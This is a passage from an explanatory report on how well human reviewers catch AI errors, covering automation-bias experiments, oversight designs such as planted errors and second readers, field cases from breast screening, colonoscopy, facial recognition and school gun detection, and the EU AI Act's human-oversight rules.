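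Disease was also unusually common in these tests. Half of the heart sounds were abnormal, and half of the ultrasounds showed severe disease. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) likewise used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer. In North American screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Readers who expect to find disease in half of cases will probably miss less of it than they would in a clinic.

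Simulated errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. Schlicker and colleagues chose heart sounds of similar difficulty for all four blocks, so the AI became less accurate but the sounds didn't become harder for people. A real system may fail mainly on faint murmurs, which a reviewer would also struggle to hear. Rosbach and colleagues reduced this problem by using a working model that made real errors.

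Other features of the experiments may make people seem worse at catching wrong outputs than they are at work. Participants knew their answers would not affect any patient, which may have made them less careful. They also had little information beyond the recording or image. A doctor in a clinic can ask about symptoms, check the patient's history or listen to the heart again, and any of these could reveal that a plausible output is wrong.

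## Which ways of organising the check catch more errors?

Extra information helps only if the reviewer uses it before accepting the AI's answer. Most remedies are meant to make this more likely. Some change what the reviewer sees and when, while others add another reader or test the reviewer with planted errors.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who settle on an answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with, so in theory the AI's answer should anchor them less. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made the original case for this in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people recruited online to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of which were wrong.

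One group answered alone and could then revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. Another had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only after clicking a button. Combined, these three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they still followed some wrong suggestions where they would have done better alone. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the designs helped people who don't enjoy demanding mental work less.

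That comparison pools three designs, so it supports making people think harder, but only indirectly supports having them judge before they see the AI's answer. Direct tests of the order have been less encouraging. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment with a failing AI. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders with 623 lay people, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and with 153 primary care physicians, who had to name skin diseases. Once participants had judged each picture both with and without the AI's answer, the order did not affect either group's accuracy.

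Xu and colleagues still recommend that people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, because seeing it first seemed to make more people defer to it. The largest increase they report for physicians was 19 percentage points, among those who also got a written explanation. But the 153 physicians were split across eight versions of the experiment, or about 19 per version, so the difference amounts to about four people.

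Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer protects reviewers from its errors only if they stick to their first judgement. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted each X-ray examination before they saw any AI feedback. Wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8% overall and by 9.6% among students.

Seeing the AI's answer first may even be better when the AI is good. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% with AI as a first opinion and 82% with AI as a second opinion, a difference that could be due to chance. But the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians who relied on it usually did well.

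On this evidence, having reviewers judge each case before they see the AI's answer can't be relied on to catch more errors, and it requires them to read every case in full. Its clearest benefit is a record of their initial judgement.

### Explanations

An explanation should let the reviewer spot faulty reasoning. In the skin study, each lay participant saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. One group got only the AI's answer and its confidence. The other groups got a heatmap of the areas that influenced the answer, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the vision-language model GPT-4V.

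| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Most of the change in accuracy came from the answer itself. Compared with the bare answer, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when the AI was wrong. It raised average accuracy only because the AI was usually right. With effects of this size, an explanation would leave average accuracy unchanged if the AI were right 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%, of the time.

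In the study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, the physicians' accuracy barely fell when the AI was wrong. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, Xu says that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. That is plausible, but part of the result has a simpler cause. The physicians had little accuracy to lose, because without AI they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases.

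Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found the same trade-off with written cases. They had 257 medical students choose among five treatments in 15 cases each, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73% of the time. Adding an explanation raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, for an average gain of 3.3 points. All the students judged each case before seeing the advice, but this didn't prevent the harm. Students who were good at the task but suitably unsure of themselves, whom many employers would consider ideal reviewers, lost the most from explanations of wrong advice, at 12.4 points.

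The form of the AI's explanation also affects how often people catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. GPT-4 supplied either one diagnosis with little or no explanation, one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while the gains from the other two formats were not statistically significant. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 25% to 31% with little or no explanation, and 63% to 80% with the ranked list.

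This is the best evidence in favour of explanations, but it is weak. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer, so better answers may explain part of the gain. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but a comparison limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong found no significant effect. The 30% figure is also based on only four wrong diagnoses.

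For an instrument reading, the most useful explanation is probably one that a reviewer can check at a glance, such as the photograph with a mark where the model placed the needle's tip. If the mark is on the needle's tail, the error is obvious, but a reviewer could miss it when reading a fluent paragraph in support of 9.7 bar. None of these experiments tested such a display.

### Showing doubt

Showing the AI's uncertainty can direct attention to likely errors, provided that the AI is less certain when it is wrong. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells along with a model's answer and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong answers had misleadingly low uncertainty scores. The experts saw a score every time, so the test can't show whether they would have agreed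 with wrong answers more often without one.

Larger experiments also give little reason to rely on confidence displays. In the skin study, lay people who saw the AI's confidence beside its answer still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, an explanation lowered performance by 6.6 points if the advice gave probabilities, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A", compared with 3.1 points if it named a single medication. They suggest that a convincing explanation makes people falsely certain despite the stated doubt.

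A warning from outside the model may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group was also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group also saw a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. It scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

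The team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had shown the need for such a measure. Physicians scored 14 points lower when the advice contained errors, despite their AI training.

The nudge combined a benchmark figure with a traffic light, and the trial can't show which one worked. The traffic light is probably more useful, because the benchmark figure is the same for every case and can't show which ones are wrong. But the light is in effect a check by other models, so it will miss errors the models share, which may make it less useful with pictures. Half of the recommendations the physicians saw also contained errors, far more than they would see in routine use.

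### A second independent reader

Another person can catch errors that every model misses, but only if that person judges independently. Neither reader should know the other's answer, and the same thing should not mislead both.

If two readers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.3², or 91%. But suppose nobody can see 15 of every 100 errors in the picture. Each reader still catches 70, all among the other 85, and together they catch about 82 if their misses among those 85 are unrelated. Showing both readers the AI's answer can also make them miss the same errors, because it may pull both toward the same wrong answer.

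Two readers also spoil more correct outputs than one. If either can change an output and each spoils 1% of the correct ones, together they spoil nearly 2%. Sending disagreements to a third person prevents much of this but adds to the cost.

A less labour-intensive design makes the AI one of the two readers. A person reads the gauge without seeing the model's answer, software compares the two readings, and another person settles any disagreement. Suppose the model misreads 2% of gauges and the person misreads 5%, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 gauges, about 68 need a third look because exactly one reader was wrong. Both are wrong on about one gauge, and the error goes undetected only if their wrong readings match. Unlike participants in the judging-first experiments, the reader cannot change a correct answer to match the AI's. A person must still read every gauge, so the design loses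 most of the labour saving that the AI was meant to provide.

Xu and colleagues suggest using second readers only when the AI's answer significantly changes the reviewer's first judgement. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed patients for disease of the larynx, or voice box, before and after seeing a card with the AI's findings. Their answers changed from wrong to right in 99 of 800 assessments and from right to wrong in 43. A second opinion on every changed answer would cover all 43 harmful changes, and most cases would not need rereading. It would not cover errors that the clinician made at the start and then kept.

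### Planted errors

With any of these designs, a manager still has to find out whether a particular reviewer is catching errors. Airports do this with threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it planted the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image. Schwaninger and Wales say the idea predates airport screening, citing a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

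In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. If the items were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them, about 100 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance.

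Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, call for a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the effect of making a test k times as long:

new reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If 100 items give a reliability of r = 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 171 items and reaching 0.9 takes about 386. The airport planted items in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to inspect about 13,300 bags to see 386 planted items.

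Scores on planted items also predicted who would do well in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that the method measures a useful skill, but weaker evidence that planted items keep screeners alert, because every screener in the study worked with them. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought that about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic, and someone who learns to spot artificial images may not get better at spotting guns.

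A deployer could do the same with AI outputs by replacing a few correct readings with wrong ones. The software would have to restore the correct reading as soon as the reviewer responded, or a planted error that the reviewer missed would become a real one. The planted errors should resemble the model's own, such as a needle read from the wrong end.

The test also needs correct outputs, to reveal when people wrongly override them. Shaoshan Liu (2026) proposes a standard stress test that mixes wrong AI advice with good advice in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, and tries out its measures on existing data from 1,074 people. In the art-judging data, people who held up better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

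### Practice and workload

Reviewers need skill as well as attention, and research on colonoscopy has raised the concern that doctors lose some of their skill when AI always helps. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring independent judgements may preserve skill but take extra time, though their experiment didn't test this. A less time-consuming version is to hide the AI's answer in a random 5% of cases, which gives reviewers regular practice and lets the deployer measure how well they currently do alone.

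Limits on how long people check without a break rest on little evidence. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, to keep their performance from declining. Yet *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes during a session, and that longer sessions would be practical for many airports. A deployer that plants errors can find its own limit by comparing the share that checkers catch early in a session with the share they catch late.

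Limiting the length of a review session helps little if the queue is too long. If a careful gauge check takes 15 seconds, a reviewer can do 80 in 20 minutes. To get through a queue of 200 in that time, the reviewer has six seconds for each and will have to skip part of the check.

### What to record

For each case, the deployer should record the AI's output, the reviewer's final decision, the time taken and, if the design asks for one, the reviewer's first judgement. Someone then has to establish the correct answer for at least a sample of cases. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment with X-ray images that also recorded the person's confidence before and after seeing the AI's answer. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends examining changes from right to wrong as well as corrections.

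*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first judgement already matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. A low override rate is also hard to interpret, because a reviewer who changes only 1% of outputs may be working with an excellent AI or may have stopped checking.

The measures below avoid this problem because they use the correct answers. The example figures are invented.

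| Measure | Calculation | Example | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong outputs corrected ÷ all wrong outputs reviewed | 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| False override rate | Correct outputs made wrong ÷ all correct outputs reviewed | 3 of 300 | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Time per case | Median time from opening a case to deciding | 12 seconds | – |

At the plant from the earlier examples, a wrong reading costs $10,000 and a check costs $5. With a catch rate of 70% and a false override rate of 1%, checking saves money once more than about 1.5% of readings are wrong. If the false override rate is actually 2.9%, that threshold rises to about 4%. A sample of 300 correct outputs is therefore too small to show whether the plant should have a reviewer. If the reviewer instead wrongly overrode 30 of 3,000 correct outputs, the interval for the false override rate would narrow to between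 0.7% and 1.4%, and the break-even error rate would be between 1% and 2%.

The time reviewers spend on each case determines how much the check costs, and can also reveal approvals made too quickly. If it takes five seconds to find a gauge's needle and read the scale, a reviewer who approves after one second hasn't read the gauge.

The deployer also needs a standard for the combined result. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if people with AI do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The clinicians who assessed patients' voice boxes met only the lower standard. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% after they saw the AI's findings, but the AI alone was right for 71.4% of the same patients. A hospital that recorded only the clinicians' improvement would not notice that the AI alone was more accurate.

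Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. For precancerous or malignant growths, the AI's findings raised the clinicians' detection rate from 53.9% to 75.0%, while the share of other cases they correctly cleared fell only from 90.6% to 88.1%. A deployer should therefore measure the catch rate separately for the most harmful errors, and plant enough of them to do so.

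## What has happened where checked AI outputs are in daily use?

The most thorough measurement of AI and reviewers working together in routine use comes from breast screening in Sweden. There is less evidence from other fields, but it covers situations where people have much less time to check an output, or fail to stop a wrong one for different reasons.

### Breast screening with one radiologist or two

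European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

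In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those in the highest category, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read almost all the others. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they saw the software's marks on suspicious areas only after finishing their own reading and switching the marks on. A radiologist always decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, and could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. The software failed on 342 mammograms, and two radiologists read those under the old procedure.

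| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, yet screening found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are typically more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

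Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published those results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* in January 2026. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI support no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so the result narrowly met that standard. The trial doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cases.

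Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher with AI support, at 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%, compared with 262/(262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it. This difference slightly overstates the benefit. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the other 65 would probably have been found in the next round anyway or would never have caused harm. Finding the first kind sooner can make treatment easier, while finding the second kind leads to unnecessary treatment, but both raise sensitivity.

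The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring, because 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and the lowest grade of cancer confined to the milk ducts did not increase. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, which rose from 67 to 100.

Fewer readings may have worked because radiologists could see from the score where cancer was more likely. A mammogram in the highest risk category is much more likely to show cancer than an average one, which should weaken the usual tendency to miss rare targets. Hernström and colleagues showed the scores partly for this reason, hoping for a "beneficial bias". But the radiologists didn't simply follow the software. Their instructions were to recall every woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in that group. If they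 had recalled the other 400, false alarms could have risen by about half.

Practice may also have helped. Sánchez notes that detection with AI was 20% higher among the first 80,033 women, a difference just short of statistical significance, and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to read with the software and came to trust it more as they saw the results of their recalls.

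MASAI tested the risk scores, the marks and the reduced reading as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also used only one AI system and one make of X-ray machine. That matters because, in the Swiss study of mammography machines, a different AI system missed far more cancers on one manufacturer's images than on the others'. Every mammogram in MASAI still had at least one human reader, so the trial didn't test screening without one.

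A 44% reduction in screen readings saves less than 44% of radiologists' total working time. The Norwegian study *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* puts one screen reading at 30 to 60 seconds. At that speed, the roughly 48,000 readings avoided in MASAI would save about 400 to 800 hours. The study found that replacing one of the two radiologists on every mammogram would have only a low to moderate effect on total workload, because radiologists at breast centres spend much of their time on other tasks.

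Many Swedish regions have nevertheless started to use AI support, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The MASAI trial is the best evidence so far that a system with fewer human checks can do as well as one with more. It is persuasive because a control group had the old procedure at the same time, and because the researchers waited two years to count the cancers each procedure had missed.

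### Colonoscopy on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, mostly while slowly withdrawing it. AI draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides on the spot whether to remove it. If the camera moves past a polyp that both have missed, the polyp may stay there for years.

Doctors measure the quality of colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, the share in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it.

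Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at what happens when doctors who are used to AI work without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

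Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. In the examinations with AI, the rate was 25.3%, also lower than before the centres had the software, but that difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change.

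Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it. In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, the two lead researchers said the size of the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Zhou adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

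A few doctors also account for much of the decline. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest drop, from 39.7% to 27.6%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this drop could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

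Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The difference matters little to a patient examined while the software is down, but it affects the remedy. Practice restores lost skill, while a reminder that the AI is off might be enough to correct a changed habit.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

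| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. Their margin of error is also wide. For experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

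If AI caused the Polish decline, that also complicates the evidence in AI's favour. After the software arrived, the detection rate in examinations with it was 2.9 points higher than in those without it, but 3.1 points lower than in examinations before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues think some randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit in this way. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already been using AI. A hospital can avoid the problem by recording how well its doctors do before it switches the software on.

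### Arrests after a face match

When police use facial recognition, they typically submit a still from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces in a database. An officer picks a candidate and is then supposed to look for independent evidence, such as an alibi or phone records. Officers usually have plenty of time for this, because the crime is often weeks old.

The check is essential because a large database is likely to contain lookalikes. Suppose it holds 10 million people, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. If the suspect isn't in the database, a search would still return about ten people, all of them innocent.

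In 2024, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky on suspicion of check fraud after a face recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. His complaint says the police department's own policy treats a match as only a lead. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, ruling that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest.

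In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four young children, as TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had matched her face using facial recognition, and she spent six months in jail. Her lawsuit alleges that the Fargo police had no corroborating evidence, according to McConvey (2026) in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. The police deny wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided the case.

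These cases fit a wider pattern of arrests in which police had no independent evidence linking the person to the crime. A Washington Post investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that officers broke their own department's rules on corroborating matches in most of the arrests it examined. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

Even when officers seek corroboration, their second check may not be independent. They often show a witness the matched face alongside photos of five other people. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, points out that the software picked that face because it resembles the suspect, so it will probably look more like the suspect than the other five do. A witness who chooses the closest face will then confirm the software's mistake. The same problem arises when two models read a gauge through the same glare.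 An alibi or a phone record is a better check because it doesn't depend on what anyone looks like.

The latest published count of wrongful arrests in the United States involving false facial recognition matches is 15. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counts Robert Dillon, who sued in June 2026, as the 15th case. Other counts are lower. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* had documented at least nine as of March 2026. The true number is probably higher than any of these counts, because some people may never learn that the police used facial recognition, and others may settle quietly.

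Detroit adopted stricter rules for police facial recognition after three wrongful arrests and a legal settlement in 2024, and searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). If nothing else had changed, the number of wrong matches would have fallen by about 91% too, but that wouldn't show that officers have become better at catching the wrong matches that remain.

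### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, after football practice, a student was sitting with a crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A gun-detection system made by Omnilert, which analyses video from the school's cameras, flagged the packet as a possible weapon.

The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after seeing that there was no weapon. But the principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who asked the local precinct for support. Several police cars arrived. Officers pointed guns at the student and handcuffed him, then searched him and found no weapon.

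The OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026) groups this case with that of Lipps and attributes both to "overreliance on AI outputs". That explanation doesn't quite fit this case, because the reviewers rejected the output. Their cancellation of the alert didn't stop the principal or the police, who were acting on the earlier message.

The district's superintendent and Omnilert both said that the system had worked as intended, because its job was to raise an alert for people to verify. That describes the software fairly, but the student's safety depended on every step from the camera to the police. The principal could act on the alert before learning the result of the review. There is a reason to allow this: if the gun is real, people could die during the wait. But it means that every cancellation must quickly reach everyone who received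 the alert.

Even a small failure rate at this stage matters if false alerts are common. Suppose a district has 100 schools and each gets one false alert a month, or 1,200 a year. If reviewers cancel all of them but 1% of cancellations fail to arrive in time, armed police will still respond to about 12 harmless objects a year. If schools had to confirm an alert's current status before anyone called the police, most of these responses would be prevented, and the check would take only seconds.

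### A missed call at Wimbledon

Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic line calling in 2025. Cameras track the ball, and a recorded voice calls "out" if it lands outside the line. The call has to come almost immediately because the players will otherwise carry on. If the system fails to make a call, the umpire can make it as a fallback. If the umpire isn't sure where the ball landed, the players replay the point.

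On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit the ball long, but it was not called out. The umpire stopped play, made a phone call and ordered a replay, and Kartal went on to win the game. Pavlyuchenkova, who still won the match, said afterwards that the umpire had told her he also saw the ball land out.

The All England Club, which runs the tournament, found that the system's operators had mistakenly switched off tracking on part of the court. Tracking was off for one game, and the system missed three calls. The umpire made two of them himself, although nobody had told him it was off. He had the authority to call the third ball out but didn't.

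The underlying problem was that the umpire could not tell whether the system was silent because the ball was in or because the system was off. Similarly, the safety operator in the fatal Uber crash got no alert that she was needed. With a light showing whether tracking was active, the umpire would have known to watch the lines himself.

The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off tracking manually. That prevents the same mistake, but not other failures. Two days later, in a match between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, a ball boy was still crossing the court when a point began, so the system did not register the serve. It then called "fault" in the middle of the rally, after a forehand that had landed well inside the court. This time the error was audible, and the umpire ordered a replay.

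### Where the checks failed

A check prevents harm only if someone notices that the output is wrong, is able and willing to stop it, and gets the correction to whoever is about to act.

| Case | Time for the check | Who checks | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Days | One or two radiologists | Seeing: radiologists still missed some cancers, though no more than under the old procedure |
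| Colonoscopy | Seconds | The examining doctor | Possibly seeing, on days without AI |
| Facial recognition | Days or weeks | Police officers | Seeing: officers didn't look for evidence that could expose the error |
| Gun detection | Minutes | School security staff | Passing on the correction |
| Line calling | About a second | The umpire | Passing on the news that the system was off, then using authority |

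The chances of success at each stage multiply. Suppose reviewers notice 95% of false gun alerts and can stop the police response in 99% of those cases, but only 80% of cancellations arrive in time. The check then prevents 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 75%, of the unnecessary responses. Training reviewers to notice every false alert would raise this to 79%, while getting every cancellation through in time would raise it to 94%. Laboratory experiments on automation bias measure only the first stage, because the task ends when the participant answers.

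More time did not reliably lead to a better check. The police had days or weeks and sometimes made no real check, while radiologists do useful work in under a minute per mammogram. The radiologists have a defined task, must record a decision on every case, and learn what happened to the women they recall. A policy that officers should treat a match as a lead provides none of this unless somebody refuses to approve an arrest without other evidence.

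### Why case reports don't give error rates

Fifteen wrongful arrests show that the check can fail badly, but not how often it does. They would be 1.5% of 1,000 arrests made after a face match, but only 0.015% of 100,000. Neither percentage would show how often officers catch a wrong match, because a match that an officer rejects leads to no arrest, lawsuit or news story. Gun alerts that reviewers cancel in time and calls that umpires make themselves also go unreported.

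Case reports also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Osorio could show that he had been somewhere else, and anyone watching a replay could see where Kartal's ball landed. A patient whose doctor misses a polyp may not find out for years, and may not connect a later cancer with that examination. The Polish and Norwegian studies could detect such misses only by comparing hundreds of examinations.

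Police forces and school districts could produce similar figures with little effort. A police force would need to publish how many searches it ran, how many candidates officers investigated and rejected, how many arrests followed, and how many of those arrests proved wrong. A school district would need to count its false alerts, the ones that reviewers cancelled, and the times police came anyway.

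## Does a legal duty of human oversight make these systems safer?

European police forces will soon have to collect some of these figures. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier systems, requires police to document each use of face recognition on recorded images and report to the authorities every year, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. It doesn't specifically require them to report how many wrong matches officers caught. A general duty of human oversight is one of the Act's main defences against wrong outputs, but it won't apply before December 2027. Nobody can measure its effect yet, so any forecast has to rely on its wording, more specific rules elsewhere and research on reviewers.

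### What the AI Act requires

The duty covers systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as identifying faces or running critical infrastructure, or because they are safety components of products such as medical devices. Under Article 14 in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider that develops a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The deployer, such as a hospital, must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

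Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. They also need a stop button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state, which for a ventilator can't simply mean switching it off.

The provider must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is weak protection, since wrong diagnostic advice from ChatGPT misled even physicians with AI training.

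The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes matching a face from a security camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check adds little if both people mistake the same strong resemblance for a match, and Article 14 doesn't require either of them to look for other kinds of evidence, such as an alibi. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not cover arrests like those of Osorio and Lipps.

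Article 15 in the European Commission's text requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no minimum. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the measure used. The choice of measure matters because a system with a high share of exact readings can still make a few dangerous errors. Systems must be as resilient to errors as possible, but a backup plan is only one of the permitted ways to achieve this.

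Many high-risk systems were to come under these articles on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed that date days before it arrived, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as face recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
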